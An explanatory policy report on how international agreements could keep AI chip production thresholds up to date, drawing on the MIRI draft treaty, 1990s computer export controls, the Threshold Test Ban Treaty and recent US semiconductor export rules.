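# How to keep AI chip production thresholds up to date in an international agreement

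## What a chip production threshold is and why it goes out of date

A chip production threshold is a level of technology or output, set in an agreement between states, above which a state must declare a chip plant to the other parties. It may cover, for example, every plant that can make chips at 28 nanometres or better, or every plant that makes more than a set number of chips a year. The purpose is to keep count of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Thresholds go out of date because chip technology changes within a few years, while treaty texts often stand for decades. A threshold that covers the right plants when the agreement is signed can later include factories that make parts for cars, or miss a plant that makes AI chips in some new way. An agreement therefore needs a clause for updating the threshold, and such clauses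 can take several quite different forms.

### How companies make an AI chip

Chip design and manufacture are mostly separate businesses. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom as the large designers. The plants, or fabs, that make their chips belong mostly to Asian firms, above all TSMC in Taiwan.

A fab makes logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Machines print the circuits of many dies at once, layer by layer, on a silicon wafer. How fine the circuits can be depends on the fab's process node, its generation of manufacturing technology. The industry names nodes in nanometres (28 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm). These names no longer match any length on the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer process and more transistors in the same area. The leading node is the most advanced one in volume production anywhere at a given time.

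A logic die on its own is of little use for AI, because large models need data to move very quickly between processor and memory. Memory makers therefore supply stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that sit right beside the logic die. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) rates memory capacity, manufacturing yield and packaging as no less important than the logic die. In packaging, a plant joins the logic die and the memory stacks into one unit. TSMC does this with a method called CoWoS. After testing, the finished chip goes onto a circuit board, and the boards go into servers.

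Very few firms can do any of this. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the whole HBM market, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print leading-edge logic. The paper also puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92 percent, but that figure comes from a 2021 source.

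Nanometres describe the production of logic dies, so a threshold set in nanometres fits memory plants poorly and doesn't fit packaging plants at all. For packaging plants, a threshold in units per year makes more sense. An agreement that covers the whole supply chain probably needs several thresholds, and they will not all go out of date at the same speed.

### What a declaration of capacity is for

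When a state declares a plant, it tells the other parties where the plant is, which processes it runs and how much it can make, and they can check these claims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the checks that inspectors would carry out in a fab, including whether the plant has the manufacturing capacity its owners claim and whether it does any unauthorised production. Inspectors can also check any limits that the agreement sets on output. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives examples of such limits, including a maximum number of chips and a rule that the plant may make only authorised designs.

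Production figures also help account for chips that have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough ceiling on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. Calculating that ceiling requires a reasonable estimate of how many chips the plants produced.

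A plant that falls under the production threshold makes chips that inspectors have little chance of finding later. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can detect a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip). Detection gets much worse below that size, although they note that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis.

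### What exists today

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force appears to contain a production threshold for AI chips. The closest in subject is the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November 2026 under Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain initiative. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes pledges against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and for the protection of critical infrastructure, but mentions no duty to declare chip plants. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", VOA's term for AI.) The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* calls Pax Silica a non-binding political declaration.

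The American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen that same month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two leaders also agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this. The White House accord with AI companies (timetable in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*) covers internal controls and auditors but not chip plants. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will take more research and testing.

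The numbers available to a drafter therefore come from draft treaties and from export controls, the rules for licensing foreign sales of chips and chipmaking machines. Governments set the export-control numbers to decide which goods need a licence, so those numbers are only indirect evidence for deciding which plants a state should declare.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, none of which gives a numerical threshold for a chip plant. Six would track chip production, three include inspections of fabs, and only two include caps on production. Four of the eight give numerical thresholds, but all of these concern computing power, either the amount used to train a model or the speed of a cluster. The strictest limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

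### The MIRI draft

One of the two proposals with production caps comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on catastrophic risks from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full treaty text with commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts development of AI far beyond human ability. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist today. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft sketches a gradual route, in which both countries begin by tracking AI hardware at home and sharing limited information. A duty to declare chip plants could plausibly come in at this early stage, well before the rest of the treaty.

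The draft defines "advanced computer chips" as chips made on processes at least as advanced as 28 nm. AI chips are the subset "designed primarily for AI computations", and the draft leaves their precise definition to an unwritten annex. Article VI requires monitoring of every facility "producing or potentially producing AI chips" and halts AI chip production wherever monitoring is not feasible. The annex is also meant to define which facilities count.

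Article VI uses the 28 nm figure directly to control trade. Parties may sell ordinary advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to states outside the agreement only with authorisation and tracking. The figure is not itself a production threshold, but it does limit which plants one could cover, because a plant whose best process is older than 28 nm cannot be making AI chips under the draft's definitions. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support. The draft sets no narrower limit, so the annex would have to draw the line somewhere between those few plants and every plant at 28 nm or better.

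Without a threshold, the parties would have to judge case by case whether something is an AI chip. Scher and colleagues think current AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips, even where the same processes make both, because AI chips have large amounts of HBM and special circuits for matrix multiplication. Elsewhere in the commentary, they say that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips. These claims can both be true if the first is about chips at the top of the range and the second is about those in the middle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also defines an AI chip by function, as one that efficiently runs the computations of AI development or deployment, but this doesn't give inspectors anything they can measure. Plants are harder to classify than chips. A fab that makes phone processors has much of what it would need to make AI logic dies, so a rule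 covering plants that could "potentially" make AI chips may apply to it.

Article VI also allows the coalition's Executive Council to limit the total number of AI chips produced each year. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but prevent a stockpile that a state could turn to building superintelligence after leaving the agreement. The draft names no figure for the limit. It does supply a unit that could serve for one, the H100-equivalent, which it ties to a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

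TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

An H100 does about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. A chip with a TPP of 31,680 would count as two H100-equivalents.

Scher and colleagues say many of their numbers are guesses that need further study. They expect revisions and would let a technical body propose new definitions, which the United States or China could veto.

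### Two drifts in opposite directions

Ordinary products keep moving onto processes that were once advanced. In the early 2010s, 28 nm was the leading node, and a threshold set there would have covered only the most capable fabs in the world. As a node ages, it gets cheaper and more plants can run it. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) already classes 12 nm and 7 nm as trailing-edge processes, with ample capacity at several manufacturers and largely predictable production. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more plants that have little to do with AI.

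This is over-capture, and it burdens states and firms with paperwork, inspections that come close to trade secrets and, under a rule like the MIRI draft's, authorisations for sales of ordinary chips. It is a reason to raise the threshold so that fewer plants fall above it.

Meanwhile, the same plant yields more AI each year. Part of the gain comes from software. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls about threefold a year. Part comes from chip design. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* argues that new designs could do well on 12 nm or 7 nm instead of 3 nm, with standard memory and packaging. This is a forecast about chips that have not yet been built, and the paper acknowledges that new entrants with good designs have failed at manufacturing before. If the forecast is right, a threshold of 5 nm would miss important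 plants that a threshold of 28 nm would still include.

Missing such plants is under-capture, and the risk of it is a reason to keep the threshold where it is or lower it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today, but that this protection weakens as dangerous AI requires less computing.

Thresholds on quantity also go out of date, and the unit matters a good deal. If a state must declare every plant that makes more than 50,000 AI chips a year, then as chips improve, a plant can produce more computing power without having to be declared. Counting in H100-equivalents solves this problem, but it doesn't account for better algorithms, which get more out of each H100-equivalent.

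The MIRI draft restricts research into AI algorithms, better AI chips and chip fabrication. If states complied, the second drift would slow sharply, but the first would continue, because a maker of car parts can move to an existing process without new research. An agreement that only required declarations would slow neither drift.

Over-capture is easy to see, and the firms it harms will complain, but under-capture may go unnoticed for years because nobody has declared the plants involved. An updating process that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to raise the threshold, whatever the state of the technology.

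### Raising, lowering and updating

Raising a threshold means that states must declare fewer plants. For a quantity, this means a larger number, such as a change from 10,000 to 50,000 chips a year. For a process node, it means a smaller number, such as a change from 28 nm to 14 nm. A change from 28 nm to 40 nm lowers the threshold, so states must declare more plants.

An agreement can handle the number in several ways, some of which combine:

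- A fixed threshold stays the same until the parties amend it.
- A scheduled threshold changes on dates written into the agreement.
- An indexed threshold follows a formula, with a published measure as its input.
- A pegged threshold sits a stated number of generations behind the leading node.
- A technical body, meaning a standing group of experts, recommends changes or decides them itself.
- In a negotiated list, the member states agree on every change, as they do in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls.

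Any of these can include a one-way ratchet, a rule that lets the threshold move in only one direction. Each also needs a default rule for what happens to the threshold if the parties don't agree on a change.

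## Measuring whether a threshold is out of date

Before the parties change a threshold, they need to know whether it is wrong and in which direction. They can check this at any date in four steps:

1. List the known chip plants, with each plant's best process node, its yearly output and the part of that output that consists of AI chips.
2. Calculate how much irrelevant output the present threshold covers and how much relevant output it misses. Do the same for a few higher and lower thresholds.
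3. Find the lowest threshold that inspectors could cope with, and the highest one that still covers every plant of concern.
4. Estimate where those two limits will be at the next review.

The idea of two limits comes from US export controls on computers in the 1990s. Researchers worked out the limits, the government used their work to justify new thresholds, and auditors then found many problems with the result.

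### Two ratios

The over-capture ratio is the share of declared output that is not AI chips:

over-capture = declared output that is not AI chips ÷ all declared output

The under-capture ratio is the share of AI chip output that escapes declaration:

under-capture = AI chip output from undeclared plants ÷ all AI chip output

Suppose the world has five chip plants. All the figures here are invented, and output is in thousands of wafers a year.

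| Plant | Best node | Total output | AI chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 nm | 600 | 150 |
| B | 7 nm | 400 | 40 |
| C | 14 nm | 500 | 10 |
| D | 28 nm | 900 | 0 |
| E | 40 nm | 600 | 0 |

With a threshold of 7 nm, states declare plants A and B. Their output is 1,000, of which 190 is AI chips, so over-capture is 810 ÷ 1,000, or 81 percent. Plant C makes 10 of the world's 200 and doesn't have to be declared, so under-capture is 5 percent. The same sums for other thresholds give:

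| Threshold | Plants declared | Over-capture | Under-capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | A, B, C, D | 92% | 0% |
| 14 nm | A, B, C | 87% | 0% |
| 7 nm | A, B | 81% | 5% |
| 5 nm | A | 75% | 25% |

A threshold of 28 nm is out of date in this example. Moving it to 14 nm would free plant D from declaring 900,000 wafers a year, and all AI chip production would still be declared. Moving it further, to 7 nm, is a harder choice because plant C would then be exempt too.

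Over-capture is high wherever the parties set the node threshold, because even plant A mostly makes products other than AI chips, such as phone processors. No node threshold could satisfy a clause that required over-capture below 50 percent. Once the ratio is high, it also changes little when the threshold captures more production. If plant E moved to 28 nm, over-capture at the 28 nm threshold would rise only from 92 to 93 percent, although states would have to declare another 600,000 wafers. A review should therefore report the number of plants and wafers as well as the ratio.

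Under-capture depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a wafer of AI chips yields 50 H100-equivalents at plant A, 20 at plant B and 5 at plant C. Under-capture at 7 nm then falls from 5 percent to 0.6 percent when measured in computing capacity. The absolute amount matters too, because that 0.6 percent is 50,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough for five data centres of the smallest size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can detect.

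Under-capture is also much harder to measure, because the evidence has to come from outside the declarations, such as sales of chipmaking machines or a count of the chips in data centres. If inspectors find more AI chips in use than declared plants and old stocks can account for, undeclared production is at least as large as the difference. Some of it may come from states outside the agreement. Changing the threshold will not bring those states' plants into the agreement, so a review should count their output separately.

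A threshold can go out of date even if no new plants are built. If a better design let plant C make 60,000 wafers of AI chips a year instead of 10,000, under-capture at 7 nm would rise from 5 to 24 percent. Over-capture would not change, because plants A and B would still be making what they made before. A review limited to declared plants would therefore miss the change.

### The range where a threshold works

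By the early 1990s, American exporters needed a licence to sell many countries a computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Computers improved so quickly that workstations came to be classed as supercomputers. In *Building on the Basics*, written at the request of the Commerce and Defense departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tried to derive a threshold from evidence.

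The method works only if some uses that matter for national security need powerful computers, some countries of concern are capable of those uses, and it is possible to control the computers. If any of these conditions fails, no threshold will do any good.

The lower bound is the level of performance that has become too widespread to control. Goodman and colleagues set it at the performance of the fastest Western machine they considered uncontrollable or the fastest machine available in countries of concern, whichever was higher. A computer was hard to control if it was small, cheap and easy to upgrade, or if dealers had sold many units. They assumed that a model would become uncontrollable about two years after its launch. In mid-1995 this put the lower bound at roughly 4,200 MTOPS.

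To find the upper bound, the researchers asked people who worked on the uses of concern what the least powerful computer that would be adequate was, then looked up its rating. One cluster of uses began at around 7,000 MTOPS and another at around 10,000. They set the upper bound at the bottom of the nearest cluster above the lower bound, so the threshold had to lie between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS.

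The choice within that range was political. A government that wanted to control everything it could would keep the threshold near 4,200, while one that cared more about exports could raise it to 7,000 and lose control of very few additional uses. Goodman and colleagues saw little reason to go higher, because technologies such as acoustic sensors and some radar processing would then no longer be controlled.

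### When the bounds cross

Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to rise to about 4,800 MTOPS in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, which is above the first cluster of uses. Controls would then no longer be able to keep those uses out of reach, wherever the threshold was set. The upper bound would move to the next cluster, at 10,000, creating a new range between 7,600 and 10,000.

This can continue as long as some important uses need computers above the lower bound. Once none do, there is no useful range left for the threshold, because setting it below the lower bound restricts machines that anyone can get, and setting it above protects no important uses. The researchers suspected that most national security uses would be possible on uncontrollable computers by the end of the decade, although they also expected new, more demanding uses to appear.

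Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. They had trouble finding uses that strongly met all three conditions.

By 2000 the bounds had arguably crossed. The threshold for sales to countries such as Russia and China was 28,000 MTOPS, but people could reach about 70,000 by clustering ordinary uncontrolled computers, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Raising the threshold to 70,000 would not necessarily have solved this, since the parts for a cluster were sold openly and clusters would keep getting faster.

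Some officials did not think a cluster was as good as a single powerful machine. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis, cited in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), found that clusters did not offer comparable capabilities. The State Department, however, argued that clusters had made effective control impossible. The agencies in effect disagreed about the lower bound by a factor of two or more, and they could not use the method to settle it.

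### What the auditors objected to

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticizes the evidence for the lower bound. The 1995 researchers called computers uncontrollable once the cost of controlling them became intolerable, but they did not calculate that cost. The number of machines they considered too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that countries such as China and Russia could not readily obtain computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

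The Commerce Department replied that foreign supply was an outdated test in a global market. This is partly fair, because American machines could leak through dealers even if no foreign firm made an equivalent. But the government could have tried to measure this leakage and had not. The two-year rule was also a judgement. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that some models might escape control after one year, in which case the lower bound would rise sooner.

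For the upper bound, the researchers were supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with powerful computers, but they described only American uses because the government had too little data on other countries' uses. This matters because the same computer is more useful to some users than to others. GAO reports that a later Energy Department study found that India and Pakistan might make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their 1998 nuclear tests, which had given them data to work with. Much of that range was below what the 1995 study considered controllable.

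Other objections concern how officials used the method. In 1996 they set a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in countries such as Russia and China, well below the study's lower bound, and could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. In 2000 the president had to report on all military uses of computers up to the new threshold. GAO counted 22 uses in his August report, although the 1998 study had identified 172.

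The officials' forecasts were no better. In January 2002 the government raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS because it expected servers of about that speed to be widely available within months. Its report named ten companies that would make them, but GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was doing so. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which wanted the higher threshold, and the Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply.

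Using two bounds may still be sound, but the bounds are only as good as the evidence for them, and a precise-looking number may be based on a guess. The parties to a chip agreement should probably publish the data and assumptions behind each bound so that another state's experts can repeat the calculation.

### From computer exports to chip plants

For production declarations, the lower bound depends on inspection capacity rather than on the need to stop a product from spreading. It is the lowest threshold at which inspectors can still check every declared plant properly. The upper bound is the highest threshold that still covers every plant able to make a worrying quantity of AI chips.

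In the five-plant example, suppose properly inspecting a plant takes 200 inspector-days a year and the inspectorate has 600. It can handle three plants, so the lower bound is 14 nm. Suppose also that the parties worry about any plant that can make 50,000 H100-equivalents a year. Plant C makes exactly that many, so the upper bound is also 14 nm, and 14 nm is the only threshold that works.

If its budget fell to 400 days, the inspectorate could handle only plants A and B. The lower bound would rise to 7 nm, while the upper bound would stay at 14 nm. The bounds would have crossed, so any threshold the inspectors could manage would miss plant C.

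Unlike the export controllers of the 1990s, the parties can hire more inspectors or inspect some plants less thoroughly. If they have 600 days, they could spend 400 on full inspections of A and B and 50 each on lighter inspections of C and D. The threshold could then be 28 nm, with 100 days left over. Goodman and colleagues similarly suggested that a low threshold might still trigger a closer look at individual sales.

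A light check will not catch everything. It might be enough for a plant that makes no AI chips and would need visible changes before it could start. It is riskier for plant C, and the parties would have to work out what kind of cheating a 50-day inspection could miss.

A threshold can also be out of date because its measure is a poor guide to performance. By 2000, government and industry experts considered MTOPS outdated, partly because it left out how fast a computer could fetch data from memory and how its parts were connected. GAO reports that experts who met in 1997 found machines whose performance differed from their rating by a factor of two. TPP, the measure behind H100-equivalents, also leaves out memory speed, so two chips with the same TPP may perform very differently on AI work. A plant just under a threshold in H100-equivalents could therefore add more usable AI computing power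 than one just above it.

### How fast the bounds move

Better algorithms lower the upper bound. Goodman and colleagues had already seen this with military software, where the computing power needed for a problem of fixed size fell over time. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed for training. At that rate, if 50,000 H100-equivalents a year is worrying today, about 17,000 would be equally worrying next year.

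Small errors in this rate compound quickly. The table starts from 50,000 H100-equivalents and compares the estimated threefold yearly fall with hypothetical twofold and fourfold falls.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 25,000 | 12,500 | 1,600 |
| Threefold | 16,700 | 5,600 | 210 |
| Fourfold | 12,500 | 3,100 | 50 |

After one year, the highest figure is twice the lowest. After five years it is 32 times the lowest, which is too wide a range to write sensibly into a treaty. The calculation also assumes that the parties care about a fixed level of ability. If they worry only about frontier models, and these models keep using more computing, the upper bound may fall more slowly or even rise.

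Chip performance is easier to measure, because a chip's TPP can be calculated from its published specifications. As a hypothetical example, if the best AI chip's TPP rose from 15,840 to 31,680 in two years, the yearly growth factor would be √2, or about 1.41. For judging a plant, however, growth in computing capacity per wafer is a better measure than growth in TPP per chip. A designer can double a chip's TPP by putting two logic dies in one package, but the plant then needs twice as much silicon for each chip.

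Faster chips are a reason to lower a threshold set in chips per year. At the illustrative rate, and with algorithms improving threefold, 50,000 of today's chips would be equivalent to about 12,000 of next year's. If the threshold is set in H100-equivalents, more plants will exceed it as chips get faster. A plant that makes 40,000 H100-equivalents today would make about 56,000 next year from the same number of wafers, and would pass a threshold of 50,000. Inspectors would then have more work, which is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Unless the inspectorate grows, the two bounds will move towards each other and may cross.

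Whether a node threshold is out of date depends on the best AI chip that a plant just outside the threshold could make. Progress at the leading node is a poor guide to this. If performance grows only because designers move to newer processes, older plants gain nothing, but if it grows because of better designs that also work at 14 or 28 nm, under-capture will rise. The parties then have reason to lower the threshold, or at least not to raise it.

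Goodman and colleagues doubted that detailed projections would hold for much more than a year, and recommended a review at least every twelve months. Checking the lower bound took little effort, since most of the information was in trade publications and sales estimates. Studying the uses of concern took more work, but those uses changed more slowly and could be studied less often. They also thought it reasonable for those who wanted looser controls to bear some of the burden of proving that a use was already beyond control. In a chip agreement, a state that wanted a higher threshold could likewise have to show that the plants it would exempt cannot make AI chips in worrying quantities.

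## Writing a fixed number

The parties could write one number into the agreement and change it only by formal amendment. This would spare them most of the work of a yearly review, which takes experts, data and a lot of argument.

There is a strong case for doing so. A company that plans a fab knows years ahead whether it will have to declare it. No state can move the number by lobbying a committee or feeding misleading figures into a formula, because there is no committee and no formula. Some numbers are also easy to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an American rule for the foundries that make other firms' chips, favours the process node because a foundry can verify it immediately. Working out a chip's performance from a design file is harder, and contracts may forbid the foundry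 to analyse the file at all. (The bureau is the export-control office of the Commerce Department.)

The best argument for a fixed number is that an H100 that can help train a dangerous model today will still be able to do so when NVIDIA sells a chip ten times as fast, and better algorithms will let it do more. Scher and colleagues' draft sets a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations on training runs, and they expect models trained at that limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, before such an agreement could take effect. Faster chips elsewhere are therefore no reason to exempt a plant that makes H100s. Anyone who wants to raise the threshold has to argue from the burden on states, firms and inspectors.

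### A limit that lasted

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It forbids underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for many years, but in 1976 each announced that it would keep to the limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December with the limit still at 150 kilotons.

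Advances in weapons technology did not make the treaty's 150-kiloton limit outdated, probably because the technology had passed that limit long before. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes an American test of 15,000 kilotons in 1954 and a Soviet one of about 50,000 kilotons in 1961. Both countries also carried out many tests above 150 kilotons in the 1960s, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty limited tests to a hundredth of the yield the United States had reached twenty years earlier.

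The kiloton is also a good unit. It measures energy, which is fairly directly related to damage, and its meaning doesn't depend on what anyone else builds. Civilian progress, such as making better phones, doesn't produce larger explosions as a by-product. The closest civilian equivalent was the use of nuclear explosions in engineering projects. A 1976 account in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* describes a companion treaty that limited each of those explosions to the same 150 kilotons.

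The treaty is a weak comparison for chips because it forbids tests above its limit, so the parties stop there. Manufacturers that cross a production threshold only have to declare it, and they will keep crossing it as their processes improve.

Even the 150-kiloton limit lost some of its force. A common formula for a warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, is:

lethality = yield^(2/3) ÷ (miss distance)²

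Halving a warhead's miss distance quadruples its lethality against hardened targets, as does increasing its yield eightfold. A 150-kiloton warhead that lands twice as close is therefore as lethal as a 1,200-kiloton one. Missiles became far more accurate after 1974, so weapons within the 150-kiloton limit became more useful against these targets. Better algorithms would make a threshold set in H100-equivalents outdated in much the same way.

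A clear number still needs an agreed way to measure it, and this limit was not easy to check, either. The Arms Control Association lists three methods: seismic monitoring, on-site inspection and hydrodynamic measurement, which records the shock wave close to the explosion. The two countries took sixteen years from the signing to agree on protocols under which they would bring the treaty into force.

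### Three lines through ordinary production

The American semiconductor controls of October 2022 are a closer test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters need a licence to send American tools or components to a Chinese fab that makes chips beyond certain fixed levels. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, gave the levels as:

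- logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, the memory that phones and laptops use for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating features in the memory array. Non-planar transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it.

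The licence requirement also applies when the exporter does not know what the fab makes. A declaration rule could likewise treat a plant as above the threshold until its owner shows otherwise. The American government had a different aim. It wanted to hold back Chinese production, and had just abandoned the goal of a "relative" advantage in favour of the largest possible lead. But the levels sort plants by what they can make, as a production threshold would.

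Manufacturers had reached all three levels years before the rule and have since gone well past them. The dates below are the manufacturers' announced dates for first volume production.

| | Level in October 2022 | First reached | Later production | Level in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14 nm | 2014–15 | 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm in 2022, 2 nm in 2025 | Unchanged |
| DRAM | 18 nm half-pitch | 2016 | About 12 nm in 2023 | Replaced |
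| NAND | 128 layers | 2019 | 232 layers in 2022, 321 in 2024 | Unchanged |

The DRAM threshold covered some ordinary production from the first day. The market research firm TrendForce found, in StorageNewsletter's *US Department of Commerce Again Imposes Restrictions on China*, that one affected factory with about 13 percent of the world's DRAM capacity had already moved beyond the threshold. Export controllers could accept this because they wanted to slow advanced chipmaking in China generally.

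The memory numbers would work badly as worldwide declaration thresholds, because states would by now probably have to declare most of the world's flash plants, few of which matter much for AI. The logic number would work somewhat better, since the phone-processor fabs it covered would at least be nearly able to make AI logic dies.

The logic definition also has a part that may stay useful longer than its number. In the December 2024 version, as summarised by the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), a logic chip counts if it has non-planar transistors or comes from a process of 16/14 nm or less. If a company called its process 17 nm, an inspector with a good microscope could still see whether the transistors were non-planar. This protects the definition against relabelling, but ordinary products would still come under it if they moved to non-planar processes.

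Fixed numbers also get copied into other rules, where an amendment can miss them. In June 2026 the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still contained a separate rule that defines older-generation memory by the 18 nm and 128-layer levels, although the export controllers had dropped 18 nm eighteen months earlier. An agreement should define each number in one place and refer to that definition everywhere else, so that one amendment updates every use.

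### Why the DRAM number needed two rewrites

The DRAM threshold captured too little. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that fabs could greatly increase memory density without reaching an 18 nm half-pitch, by using more compact memory cells or stacking DRAM dies. The old definition also missed HBM, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, so a plant could make the memory of greatest concern without meeting the definition.

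The December 2024 rule replaced half-pitch with two criteria. A DRAM chip counted as advanced if its memory cell took up less than 0.0019 square micrometres or it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

These figures came from an industry roadmap's description of 18 nm DRAM, and it is possible to see where the first one comes from. In the usual layout, a DRAM cell covers an area equal to six squares whose sides are one half-pitch long:

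6 × 18 nm × 18 nm = 1,944 nm² ≈ 0.0019 µm²

For a single flat die, the cell criterion was roughly the old number in new units. The density criterion was new in that it divides the capacity of a whole stack by the area the stack covers. A die that holds 0.15 gigabits per square millimetre is well below the limit on its own, but a stack of eight such dies holds 1.2 gigabits per square millimetre and is far above it.

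Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the numbers again, to a cell area of 0.0026 square micrometres and a density of 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. The roadmap had described a theoretical 18 nm chip, but the DRAM that fabs actually made at that generation was less dense, so the December numbers had missed plants that officials had meant to cover since 2022. The new cell area is about a third larger than the roadmap's. The bureau also added a third criterion, more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die. These are vertical connections that dies in an HBM stack need to exchange data.

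The December rule's preamble also contains a smaller error. It gives the density limit in gigabits but explains density in gigabytes per square millimetre. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so anyone who followed the explanation literally would have calculated one-eighth of the correct density.

Half-pitch described one way of making dense memory, and engineers found others. Density should hold up better as a threshold when methods change, because it describes the result. Elsewhere in the December rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same reasoning to chipmaking machines. It dropped the criterion that certain machines keep wafers in a high vacuum or inert atmosphere between steps, because that can vary from one system to another, and relied on what the machines could do.

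Its new limit on HBM exports goes further in this direction, covering stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that level. Consumer memory is not built for such speeds, so the limit falls between the two kinds of product. Officials chose speed per unit of area over total speed so that chip designers could not avoid the limit by using a larger number of smaller stacks.

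However, better parameters did nothing to prevent over-capture. The revised DRAM definition still describes a generation of memory from around 2016, and ordinary DRAM gets denser every few years. The number in the gap will also go out of date if consumer memory becomes fast enough to reach it.

### Products just under the line

The October 2022 rule also limited exports of finished chips. According to Kendler, an exporter needed a licence only if a chip could both perform more than 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The first condition corresponds to a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800.

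Semiconductor Engineering's *Week In Review* reported that within weeks NVIDIA was offering a chip in China, the A800, that met the new rules. It was as fast at calculation as NVIDIA's A100, which the rule covered, but it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Because the rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions, NVIDIA needed to reduce only one of the two speeds, and it chose the one that mattered less to its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security later learned that some chips the rule didn't cover were nearly as capable of training AI models as those it did.

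The bureau tightened the limits in October 2023. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, whatever the speed of its connections. It also covers a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density, meaning TPP per square millimetre of die, is at least 5.92. The density condition deals with small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 falls outside the category only if its die is larger than 1,600 ÷ 5.92, or about 270 square millimetres. A designer can still stay below the density limit, but has to use more silicon for each unit of computing power.

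The new limits covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card NVIDIA sold mainly to gamers. Its published specifications give a TPP of about 5,285. NVIDIA then released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of roughly 4,700, just under the limit.

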